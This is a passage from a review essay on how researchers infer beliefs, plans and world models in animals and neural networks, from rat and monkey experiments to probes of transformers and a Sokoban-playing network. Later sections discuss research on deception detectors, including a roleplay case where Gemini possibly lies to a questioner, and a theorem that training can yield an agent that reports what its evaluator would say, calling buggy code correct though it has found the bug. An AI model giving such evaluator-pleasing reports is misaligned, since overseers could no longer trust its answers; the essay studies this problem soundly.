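Animals seem to use strategies like the sophisticated imitator's. The subjects in *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference* performed a two-step task and used where they found rewards to infer which place was better. Many theories treat dopamine, a chemical messenger, as the brain's signal for model-free learning, but manipulating it with light indicated that it did not cause the animals to update these inferences. A simple neural network that learned to predict its observations, combined with a model-free learner that chose the actions, reproduced the pattern of choices usually taken as a sign of planning.

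In *The geometry of context-dependent biased decisions during learning*, Nogueira, Esteki and colleagues (2026) trained macaques to judge the direction of a stimulus while the rewards switched unpredictably between favouring leftward and rightward choices. Early in training, the monkeys took several trials to adapt to a switch. Later, a single unexpected outcome changed both their choices and their reaction times. Nogueira and colleagues call this a hallmark of model-based inference. The rapid change rules out a slow adjustment of stored values, but a two-state memory that flips after an unexpected outcome could also produce it. Monkeys that had to learn such a rule would also be expected to adapt gradually at first.

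How long a rat is willing to wait for a reward can reveal the hidden state it has inferred. *Researchers Reveal How the Brain Forms Hidden-State Inferences* (AZoLifeSciences, 2025) describes an experiment in which rats waited longer for 20 microlitres of water when the other available rewards were small than when they were large. The published abstract, reproduced in Neuroscience News' *Brain’s Hidden Inference Engine Revealed*, reports that switching off the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, impaired the updating of beliefs about the hidden state. Activity there reflected the inferred state only in rats that used inference. The impairment is stronger evidence than a correlation, but it shows only that the updating depends on the region. Showing that the region holds the belief would require changing the belief there and finding that the rat's waiting time changed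 to match.

### Storing where actions lead in the long run

Between stored values and a full model lies the successor representation. It records how often an animal that starts in state $s$ can expect to visit each other state $s'$, with later visits counting for less:

$$M(s,s') = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, \mathbf{1}(s_t = s') \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\right] \qquad V(s) = \sum_{s'} M(s,s')\,R(s')$$

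The symbol $\mathbf{1}(s_t = s')$ equals 1 if the animal is in $s'$ at time $t$ and 0 otherwise, and $R(s')$ is the reward there. The animal learns $M$ by moving around and can calculate a value with one round of multiplication instead of simulating possible futures step by step.

A learner of this kind passes both classic tests. Ten days of wandering through a maze without food would fill in $M$, and a single reward would then change the value of every position at once. After a devaluation, $R$ changes for one food, and the value of the lever that leads to it falls. The learner also behaves like the planner in the two-step task, because its record for each first choice contains the same 70 and 30 percent probabilities. Reversing the transitions would not distinguish the two, because every trial starts with the first choice and so lets the learner correct its record.

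A successor learner's weakness is that its record describes whole journeys, so learning that a later step has changed does not correct the record for earlier places. Suppose a rat knows that a left corridor leads through room 1 to a box with food, and a right corridor leads through room 2 to an empty box. If the experimenter shows the rat that the food has moved to the other box, both a planner and a successor learner will take the right corridor on the next run. Now suppose the food stays where it is, but the experimenter swaps the exits of the two rooms and lets the rat explore only from the rooms onwards. A planner will combine the old first step with the new second step and go right. A successor learner will still go left, because nothing has updated its record for the corridors.

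*A general model of hippocampal and dorsal striatal learning and decision making* combines a learner of this kind, representing the hippocampus, with a model-free learner, representing the dorsal striatum. It applies the pair to Daw's task, in which human choices fall between the model-free and model-based predictions. Akam and colleagues see the successor representation as another way to approximate planning with little computation, and they suggest treating the distinction between model-free and model-based learning as a spectrum. That fits the idea of a world model as information about the effects of actions, since a system may have this information for some changes and lack it for others.

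### Fitting a POMDP to an animal

The tests so far give a yes-or-no answer, or a weight between two strategies. Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, instead try to recover the content of an animal's model. They assume that the animal solves a POMDP optimally but may be wrong about how the world works, and they look for the POMDP that makes its actions most probable.

Their example is a foraging task with two boxes. Food appears and disappears in each box at random, and a coloured light gives an unreliable hint about whether it is there. The animal can walk between the boxes, rest, or press a button to open one. The unknown parameters $\theta$ include how fast the animal thinks food comes and goes, how reliable it thinks the colours are, and how much it dislikes pressing and walking. For any guess at $\theta$, a computer solves the POMDP, works out the beliefs the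 animal would have had after each observation, and calculates the probability of each action. As in MacDermott and colleagues' measure, this probability is proportional to an exponential of the action's value, which here is its long-term value given the current belief. The animal therefore doesn't always choose the best action. The computer then adjusts $\theta$ to make the recorded actions more probable, repeating until the fit stops improving.

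Wu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated agent with false assumptions. Food appeared in the first box with probability 0.15 per step and disappeared with probability 0.05, while the agent assumed 0.2 and 0.1. If the colours are ignored, the agent would give food a probability of 0.34 two steps after emptying the box, when the correct figure is 0.27. Pressing cost 0.3 and food was worth 1, so if only the next press counted, pressing would be worthwhile only when the probability of food exceeded 0.3, and the agent would press too soon. The method recovered the agent's assumptions and costs from its actions.

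An impatient press does not by itself reveal a false belief. An agent with correct beliefs would also press after two steps if pressing cost it only 0.25. Over a long record the explanations can come apart, because a lower cost makes the agent press on weaker evidence of any kind, whereas a faster assumed rate changes only how its belief grows with time. But separating beliefs from rewards in this way depends on several assumptions:

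- The animal knows the structure of the task and can be wrong only about the numbers.
- Its rewards come from a short list, here food, rest and a fixed cost for each action.
- It acts rationally on its beliefs, apart from random errors of the form above.
- The experimenter sees everything that the animal senses.
- The assumed numbers stay the same throughout the recording.

In inverse rational control, the experimenter supplies most of the POMDP, so the method does not infer beliefs and goals from behaviour alone. The short list of rewards excludes contrived goals that would fit any behaviour. Even then, the search may stop at parameter values that are better than nearby values but not the best overall.

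The simulated agent also met the method's assumptions by design, and a real animal may not. *Frugal inference for control* studies agents that must spend time, memory and energy to keep their beliefs precise. Such an agent might let old evidence fade because retaining it isn't worth those resources. A fit that left out these demands could wrongly suggest that the agent believes the world changes quickly.

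### Comparing estimates with neurons

*Rational thoughts in neural codes* (2020) uses inverse rational control to interpret neural activity. If the fitted beliefs are real, it should be possible to find them in the brain. According to Pitkow's summary of this work, he and his colleagues tried this on an artificial neural network they had trained to forage, and recovered the properties of the network that implemented the beliefs.

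The closest experiment on animals is by Shahidi, Franch and colleagues (2024), in *Population coding of strategic variables during foraging in freely moving macaques*. It did not fit a POMDP. Two monkeys moved freely between two boxes 120 centimetres apart while a wireless device recorded from their dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region involved in memory and planning. After each reward, the next one arrived at a random time and stayed until the monkey pressed the button. If rewards take $\theta_0$ seconds to arrive on average, the chance of finding one after waiting $t$ seconds is

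$$1 - e^{-t/\theta_0}$$

With an average of 15 seconds, a monkey has a 28 percent chance after waiting 5 seconds and a 63 percent chance after waiting 15.

The monkeys behaved as if they knew that waiting helps. An unrewarded press after a short wait made their next wait 10 percent longer, while one after a long wait made it 42 percent longer. Shahidi and colleagues then used the neural activity before each press to estimate how long the monkey had waited and what share of recent rewards had come from the current box. These estimates were better than the true values at predicting whether the monkey would stay or leave and how long it would wait next, but worse at predicting whether the press would be rewarded.

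One would expect this pattern if the neurons carried the monkey's own, partly mistaken, estimates. But it does not show that the monkey holds a belief in the POMDP sense. A timer and a running average would supply both quantities, and a simple rule could turn them into a decision without calculating the probability of food. The experiment also did not alter the neural estimates to see whether the monkey's choices would change too.

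Shahidi and colleagues show that an overall pattern of choices reveals little about an animal's internal model. Animals often divide their presses between two options roughly in proportion to the rewards they get from each. A simulated forager that left a box after a certain number of unrewarded presses reproduced this pattern almost as well as one that used the exact probability of food in both boxes.

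### Which alternatives survive

| Test | Excludes | Leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Latent learning | Values learned only from rewarded runs | A successor representation, or an existing habit and new eagerness |
| Devaluation with two levers | A stored value for each lever | A single link from lever to food, or a successor representation |
| Two-step task | Repeating whatever last led to a reward | Rules based on where rewards occur, or a successor representation |
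| Two-step task with reversals | Fixed rules from the place of reward to an action | Rules for combined hidden situations, or a successor representation |
| Inverse rational control | Parameter values that predict the actions less well | Any reactive rule that the experimenter has not also fitted |

The two-step task requires more elaborate predictions than devaluation, but devaluation guards better against a table of ready-made answers. A rat that has never been ill from the pellets has had no chance to learn how to respond to the lever once they have made it ill. In the two-step task, the same kinds of change recur hundreds of times, so an animal can learn a rule that makes planning unnecessary. Swapping the exits in the maze once for each rat, with no earlier practice at such swaps, would require a prediction over two steps and leave the rat no time to learn the answer.

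## What looking inside trained networks adds

An experimenter studying a monkey can record from only a small share of its neurons. With an artificial neural network, she can read every internal value, change any of them and rerun the same situation. She can therefore check whether a system that acts as if it had a model of the world contains one and uses it. This check is worth making only if behaviour doesn't already settle the question. The best-known argument that behaviour doesn't settle it is about a machine that holds a conversation by looking up its replies.

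### A table that can hold a conversation

In a Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and has to tell which is which. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block imagines programmers who list every conversation that two people could type in an hour and keep those in which one side's remarks are always sensible. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and types the next line. After the judge's reply, it looks for a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on. The machine would pass the test, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every answer. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it.

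The obvious objection is that no such table could exist. Block supposes that there are $10^{15}$ meaningful 20-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, which gives $10^{1500}$ possible conversations. He also describes a version that stores only one reply to each remark. If the judge types half the sentences, this version still needs about $10^{750}$ branches, while the observable universe contains roughly $10^{80}$ atoms.

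Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is arguing against a definition of intelligence as a capacity for sensible replies. But Turing may not have intended a definition. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, reports that Copeland and Proudfoot read Turing as claiming only that a machine which does well in the actual world thinks. He also reports that Dowe and Hajek proposed requiring the program to be of reasonable size, so that it must have compressed its information about the world. Block had considered a similar condition, that a system must avoid an exponential explosion of search. He thinks anyone who adds such a condition has already accepted that internal processing matters.

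The size of the table is a good reason for someone studying an actual network to rule it out. A network with a few billion adjustable numbers that can sustain any hour-long conversation must exploit regularities in language and in what people talk about. But its compactness does not show which regularities it exploits, or whether they amount to a model of the world. Block suggests that a few stored conversations and some verbal tricks might do as well in a Turing test as most people would. He also describes a computer that reproduces a philosopher's replies by calculating the paths of all the particles in her body. Block doubts that this machine would be intelligent either, even though it needs no enormous table.

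McDermott disputes the argument by starting with an intelligent program. A programmer could apply automatic transformations to it that trade calculation for storage until only a table remains. Nobody would have had to think of the answers in advance, so McDermott sees no reason to deny the table whatever mental states one would grant the original program. The tiger counter was derived in a similar way. Whatever one says about its intelligence, the derivation removed a stored figure for the reliability of hearing, which an engineer could test for.

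### Beliefs as points in a triangle

To look for beliefs inside a network, an experimenter needs to know what the correct beliefs would be. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, therefore generated their own sequences of symbols from processes with a few hidden states. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next symbol from the earlier symbols alone. Because they knew the transition probabilities, they could use Bayes' rule to calculate what an ideal observer would believe about the hidden state after every sequence.

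In the lost-keys example, suppose the keys may be in the hall, the kitchen or the bedroom, and between beeps a flatmate moves them to each of the other two rooms with probability 0.05. A beep seems to come from the correct room 85 percent of the time and from each of the others 7.5 percent of the time. If all three rooms start out equally likely, one beep that seems to come from the hall gives the hall a probability of 0.85 and the other rooms 0.075 each. A second raises the hall's probability to 0.97, and a beep that seems to come from the kitchen then leaves 0.54 for the hall, 0.42 for the kitchen and 0.04 for the bedroom. Together, the three probabilities make up a belief, which can be plotted as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one room. The points for all possible sequences of beeps can form an intricate pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

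One of the processes Shai and colleagues used has three hidden states and produces such a pattern. As a probe, they used a linear regression to predict the ideal observer's three probabilities from the network's residual stream, the list of numbers a transformer carries from layer to layer for each symbol. The probabilities predicted from the trained network's activations closely reproduced the fractal pattern. The same kind of regression produced no such structure early in training, so the pattern was not an artefact of the probe.

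Shai and colleagues found that a network trained to predict the next symbol stored more than the probabilities of that symbol. The evidence came from a second process, which produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. Once an observer knows where the triplets begin, the second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first bit was. The beliefs after a first bit of 0 and a first bit of 1 therefore give the same prediction for the next symbol. They differ only about the next two symbols taken together, which will match after a 0 and differ after a 1. The activations of all the network's layers taken together kept such beliefs apart. The last layer alone did not fully do so, which makes sense because it only has to supply the next prediction.

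Later papers describe how the networks depart from ideal updating. Bayes' rule updates beliefs one symbol at a time, whereas a transformer's attention mechanism combines information from all earlier symbols in parallel. Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations*, adjusted the equations for ideal prediction to account for this parallel processing. The adjusted equations predicted the patterns that the first attention layer produces, and later layers brought those patterns closer to the ideal beliefs.

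*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) considers worlds with several hidden parts. A joint belief about ten independent variables with three values each needs $3^{10} - 1 = 59{,}048$ numbers, while ten separate beliefs need 20. The transformers learned separate beliefs when the parts were independent. Early in training, they tended to do so even when the parts were not independent, with some loss of accuracy. Here a limit on size shapes what a network represents, as we would expect from the argument from compactness.

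### Networks that have to act

These transformers predict but do not act. In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) trained recurrent networks, which carry an internal state from step to step, to solve POMDPs. The networks learned by trial and error to estimate the value of each action. In one task, the agent sees at the start of a corridor which way to turn at the far end, and has to remember this on the way.

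Lambrechts and colleagues measured the mutual information between the network's state and the correct belief, meaning how much one reveals about the other. It rose during training and was higher in networks that earned more reward. As a control, they added hidden variables that had no bearing on the best action. Information about the beliefs over these variables fell during training. The networks discarded information that did not affect their choices, as the three-state controller for the marketing problem does.

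Mutual information is a weaker measure than the fit of a linear regression. The correct belief is a function of the history, so a network that stored every sensor value would have as much information about the belief as possible without having calculated it. The control with irrelevant variables makes this explanation unlikely here, because a network that stored everything would have kept the irrelevant information too.

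### From decoding to use

Even a perfect probe shows only that an analyst can calculate a belief from the network's activations. The probe may do some of that calculation itself. A flexible enough probe could learn Bayes' rule and apply it to a stored list of sensor values, so researchers prefer linear probes and compare them with probes that see only the raw input.

The belief may also have no effect on the output. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that an internal feature that tracks deception could be causally important or just a "side product". The thermometer glued to the doorstop is an extreme case of a side product. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, defines the control needed for free will as requiring that a system's beliefs and desires be "difference-making causes" of its actions.

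To test whether a network uses the belief that a probe decodes from its activations, an experimenter changes those activations and lets the network continue. If the belief drives the output, the output should change to what would be right under the new belief. Poorer performance alone is weak evidence, because almost any damage to a network can cause it. In the keys example, moving the activations from "probably the hall" to "probably the kitchen" should raise the predicted chance of a beep from the kitchen by the amount Bayes' rule requires, and should leave unrelated predictions alone. The experimenter also has to compare the change with a random one of the same size, since large changes can push a network into states it never enters on its own.

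Failing to decode a belief from a network does not settle whether the network has it, either. Smith and colleagues describe a chess program that often attacks by moving one piece out of another's way. An opponent can use this habit to predict the program's play, even if the program finds each such move by searching through possible positions and has no internal feature that represents the habit. Smith and colleagues follow Dennett in holding that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief to it predicts its behaviour. On this view, an explicit internal representation may be enough for a belief but is not necessary.

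### Plans inside a Sokoban player

The clearest case of researchers going from decoding to intervention involves the puzzle game Sokoban. The player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid and cannot pull them, so a box pushed into the wrong corner is stuck. A good player has to think several pushes ahead. In *An investigation of model-free planning*, Guez and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network to play by model-free reinforcement learning. Its design included neither the rules of the game nor a procedure for searching through moves. Yet the network solved more levels when it had extra steps of computation before its first move, which suggested that it was planning.

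Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plans in the network's internal state, which has a grid layout that matches the board. They trained linear probes on the activations at each square to predict two things that a plan would have to specify: the direction from which the player will next step onto the square, if at all, and the direction in which a box will next be pushed off it, if at all. As a control, they trained similar probes on the board itself, because some future moves can be guessed from the position alone. The probes on the network's activations did considerably better.

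Bush and colleagues followed the decoded plans through successive steps of computation and saw paths grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, a pattern called bidirectional search. The plans became more accurate when the network had extra steps of computation before moving. The network's ability to benefit from these extra steps appeared at around the same point in training as the plans did.

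For the intervention, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one, where the network normally takes the short route. They then added the probe's direction vectors to the activations at a few squares, so that the internal plan pointed along the long route. In most cases the network followed it. If the plan were only a by-product of the network's computation, changing it would not have changed the route. The effect was also specific, because the network still carried out a sensible plan.

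The result concerns plans, which differ from both beliefs and world models. The player sees the whole Sokoban board, so the network does not need a belief state about the position. A plan specifies which actions to take, but not their effects. In principle, a network could produce good plans by matching patterns in the layout of the walls, without representing how boxes move.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeq and colleagues, 2025) also studies a network of this type, and its findings make pattern matching less likely. It traces how particular weights extend a planned path from one square to the next, forwards and backwards. Taufeeq and colleagues describe these weights as a transition model. Activation strengths act like values, in that they determine which branch of a plan survives. The network differs from a textbook search program in some ways, such as treating each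 box separately instead of representing whole positions.

So a model-free agent can learn to use information about the effects of its actions, which Richens and colleagues' theorem could not show from the policy alone. An even stronger test, like the one for the Bayesian program, would be to edit the weights that encode how boxes move, for example so that a pushed box slides two squares. The test would then check whether the network plans correctly for the new game without further training.

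### Good predictions without the expected model

Other networks predict well without having learned the model their designers expected. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on orbits in simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' future positions accurately. If it had learned Newton's mechanics, it should have adapted easily to a related task, so they trained it further on a limited number of examples to output the force on each planet. Its outputs were inaccurate, and the formulas they fitted to those outputs made no physical sense and differed from one set of solar systems to another.

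Their method, an inductive bias probe, gives the network small new tasks that fit the suspected world model and examines how the network extends them to cases it has not seen. It does not read activations. A network that organises its knowledge around that model should treat two situations alike when they are equivalent under the model. In the board game Othello, they found that networks tended to group positions by which moves were legal next, even when the boards differed. This resembles the last layer of Shai and colleagues' transformer, where distinctions that do not affect the next symbol begin to disappear.

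In an earlier study, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a transformer trained on taxi routes in Manhattan produced turn-by-turn directions that were almost always valid. But the street map that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from those directions contained impossible streets. When they forced the network to take occasional detours, many of its routes failed, although a person who knew the city would have found another way.

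These results are compatible with the evidence for belief states. The best way to predict a sequence is to apply Bayes' rule to the process that generates it, and Shai and colleagues used processes so small that their networks could come close to doing this. By contrast, the best prediction of a planet's next position requires much less than a theory of gravity. A planet on an elliptical orbit stays on it, so anyone who has worked out the ellipse can predict the planet's path without considering force. The orbit network may well contain a usable model of ellipses. It lacked a model of gravity, which would have helped with a different question that interested the researchers but was not part of predicting orbits. The taxi network's failure is more serious, because finding a route after a detour is part of the task its directions suggested it had mastered.

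### What does a language model believe?

An experimenter studying a small transformer or a network that plays Sokoban knows the task and can calculate what the system should believe or plan, but she usually doesn't know the beliefs or goals of a large language model. Smith and colleagues came to this problem through attempts to build deception detectors, which are meant to flag a model that is trying to cause a false belief for some purpose. Testing such a detector requires examples that are definitely deceptive or definitely honest, and labelling them requires knowing what the model believes and wants.

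On one account, an observer who knows any two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions can reasonably guess the third. She can usually assume an animal's desires, since an animal near food probably wants to eat, but she can't make similar assumptions about a language model. Asking the model about its beliefs or desires only gives her more actions to interpret, because in a conversation its statements are its actions. If a person says that a shop is closed and then walks there to buy milk, the walk shows that she believes it is open. When a model makes two contradictory statements, the observer has no separate action to show which one it believes.

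Smith and colleagues give an example from MASK, a test of honesty that counts an answer as dishonest if it contradicts facts given in the instructions. The instructions cast the model as a secret service agent guarding classified documents, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that everything was secure. It also described its posture, steady voice and unwavering eyes, as a novelist would. The answer may be a lie, or it may be fiction the user asked for. When they told the model to stop roleplaying and describe itself, it nearly always did so.

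In another case, they told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, another company's model. Gemini kept to this identity under most questioning, which they take as a sign that the instructions had changed its belief. They rejected the explanation that it was simply following instructions, because telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. This is suggestive but not conclusive, since "pretend" is a different instruction that leaves the model freer to stop.

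A change in belief can affect behaviour in exactly the same way as a change in desire. Suppose a pedestrian goes to café A on 60 percent of her outings, to B on 30 percent and to C on 10 percent. If she comes to believe that A has closed but her preferences stay the same, she will go to B 75 percent of the time and to C 25 percent. She will do the same if she still believes A is open but no longer wants to go there.

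Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, built a network that infers beliefs and desires from simulated journeys of this kind, among 24 places in six categories. It estimates which places the walker believes are open and which she likes, then predicts her destination from these estimates and her current path. If an experimenter changes the estimate so that she believes a place is closed, the predicted chance of her going there falls. But Doering and colleagues accept that any finite record of behaviour fits many combinations of mental states. They trained the network on the walkers' true beliefs and preferences, supplied by the simulator, and do not claim that behaviour alone would identify them. The editable beliefs are also part of the observer's network, so changing them alters its prediction without affecting the walker.

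Researchers can try to give a language model a chosen belief by training it on many documents in which some invented fact is true. Smith and colleagues find the method useful but note that the training sometimes fails, particularly when the fact is implausible, and that someone still has to check whether the model now believes it. The method therefore doesn't supply the missing labels by itself. Shai and colleagues could train their probes on the correct probabilities because they had written the process, but a probe for a language model's beliefs needs labels that come from some earlier judgement about what the model believes.

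### Training a system to report its beliefs

Much of this work would be unnecessary if a model reported its beliefs honestly. Training it to do so, even on matters its developers cannot check, is called eliciting latent knowledge. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no training method can guarantee success if it relies only on feedback about behaviour.

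They represent the world as a network of causes with some variables that the developers observe and others that they do not. The agent has its own, possibly mistaken, version of this network, written $\mathcal{M}^A$. Its answer $y$ to a question about a variable $Y$ is honest if no other value seems more likely to it, given what it observes:

$$\Pr_{\mathcal{M}^A}(Y = y \mid \text{observations}) \;\geq\; \Pr_{\mathcal{M}^A}(Y = \hat{y} \mid \text{observations}) \quad \text{for every } \hat{y}$$

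A football referee who trusts linesmen who are right 99 percent of the time is honest when he repeats their mistaken call, although what he says is false.

To show how training can go wrong, they describe an agent that labels computer code as correct or incorrect. Suppose an engineer checks 10,000 simple pieces of code and labels them all correctly. One agent learns to answer whether the code is correct, and another learns to answer whether the engineer would call it correct. Both agents get full marks on these pieces. Their answers differ only later, on code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice. The second agent calls that code correct even if it has found the bug.

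The theorem has these premises:

- The training reward reflects the evaluator's best guess.
- The evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other circumstances.
- The training method is indifferent between all agents that perform optimally in training.

Training may therefore produce the agent that imitates the evaluator. This follows almost immediately from the last premise, because the imitator is one of the optimal agents. The theorem does not establish how likely this is. A method that favoured honest agents for some other reason, such as their internal structure or simplicity, would not meet the premise. Friedl and colleagues themselves suggest using interpretability methods to provide feedback.

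A companion result, which does not assume indifference, is that every optimal agent is an imitator if the evaluator's mistakes follow a pattern the agent can learn. Suppose the engineer wrongly rejects all code that uses a certain library, and such code makes up 2 percent of the training set. The honest agent then scores 98 percent and the imitator 100 percent.

Both results assume the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables, so every question has a clear meaning for the agent. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that an advanced system may not share its developers' concepts. They also rely on Richens and Everitt's theorem to show that a capable enough agent with enough information will believe the truth. The imitator may therefore have an excellent world model. Even if an analyst established this from the imitator's behaviour, they still wouldn't know whether its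 answers reflect what the model implies.

### Scoring agency with a POMDP

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, propose using POMDPs to measure how much agency an AI system has. Active inference is the branch of the free energy principle that deals with action. In their POMDPs, the system has beliefs about hidden states and, in place of rewards, preferences over what it will observe. It chooses actions that it expects to bring preferred observations or reduce its uncertainty. For Wilson and colleagues, an agent's actions must rest on beliefs and desires, follow rationally from its world model, and be explainable by its internal states. They argue that a system built this way meets all three conditions.

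Their measure is empowerment, the greatest amount of information that an agent's choice of action could carry about its next observation:

$$\max_{p(a_t)} I(A_t; O_{t+1})$$

Empowerment has been calculated for a simulated animal in a T-shaped maze. One arm holds cheese and the other a shock, with even odds of which is which. The animal can go left, go right, or visit a cue that shows where the cheese is. At the start, going left and going right have the same expected results, so the animal has only two distinguishable options and an empowerment of 1 bit. If it enters an arm, it is trapped there, so every later action leads to the same observation and empowerment falls to 0. If it visits the cue first, all three actions have different predictable results, and empowerment rises to $\log_2 3$, or about 1.585 bits.

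Wilson and colleagues describe these scores as low, intermediate and high agency. They suggest controlling systems with no agency through physical constraints and those with high agency by influencing their preferences. The scores are useful for measuring how much control an animal's position and knowledge give it, but they are a poor basis for classifying systems, because the same animal can receive all three at different moments. An ordinary heating switch also scores 1 bit, because its two positions reliably produce different readings.

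The score also depends on the observer's description. Wilson and colleagues report that in a standard software version of the maze, which also records the animal's position, empowerment is already at its maximum before the first move. They had to design a simpler maze to see the effect. If we count only the actions the animal's preferences leave open, an animal that always pursues the cheese scores 0 throughout.

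The proposal has not yet been tested against the difficulty that Smith and colleagues raise. Wilson and colleagues wrote the simulated animal's beliefs and preferences by hand, and set its beliefs about the maze to the truth, so they already had the explanation for its actions. To score a language model in the same way, someone would have to find its hidden states, beliefs and preferences, and the method does not include a way to do that.

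### Approximate beliefs and shifting goals

Biehl and Virgo's definition gives a criterion for success in such a search, but a trained network would probably be too inexact to meet it for the intended POMDP. The beliefs in Shai and colleagues' transformers, for example, only approximate the correct ones. Piotrowski and colleagues showed that some of the errors are systematic, so allowing for a little random noise would not be enough. A useful definition would have to specify how large an error is acceptable and for which beliefs.

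Active inference allows approximate beliefs, but it treats every choice as the best one given the system's beliefs and preferences. Wilson and colleagues say that apparent irrationality must come from wrong beliefs, unusual preferences or false assumptions in the model. Under that rule, a Sokoban network that runs out of time to finish its search must be described as having unusual preferences or wrong beliefs. The simpler explanation is that the network needed more steps, which one can test by giving it more.

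A standard POMDP also has a single fixed reward function, whereas a language model's apparent goal can change with one line of instructions. An observer could attribute a new POMDP to the model whenever the instructions change, or attribute one large POMDP in which the user's wishes are part of the hidden state and the reward is for satisfying them. In the large POMDP, new instructions are evidence about those wishes, so they change the model's beliefs rather than its goal. Both descriptions can fit the same replies, much as the pedestrian's new route could be explained by either a closed café or a change of taste.

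Interventions could help choose between the two descriptions if they correspond to different internal structures. If some set of activations represents the user's wishes, changing it should alter what the model tries to achieve in many conversations without changing its answers to factual questions. If each instruction instead triggers its own set of responses, no single change will have that effect.
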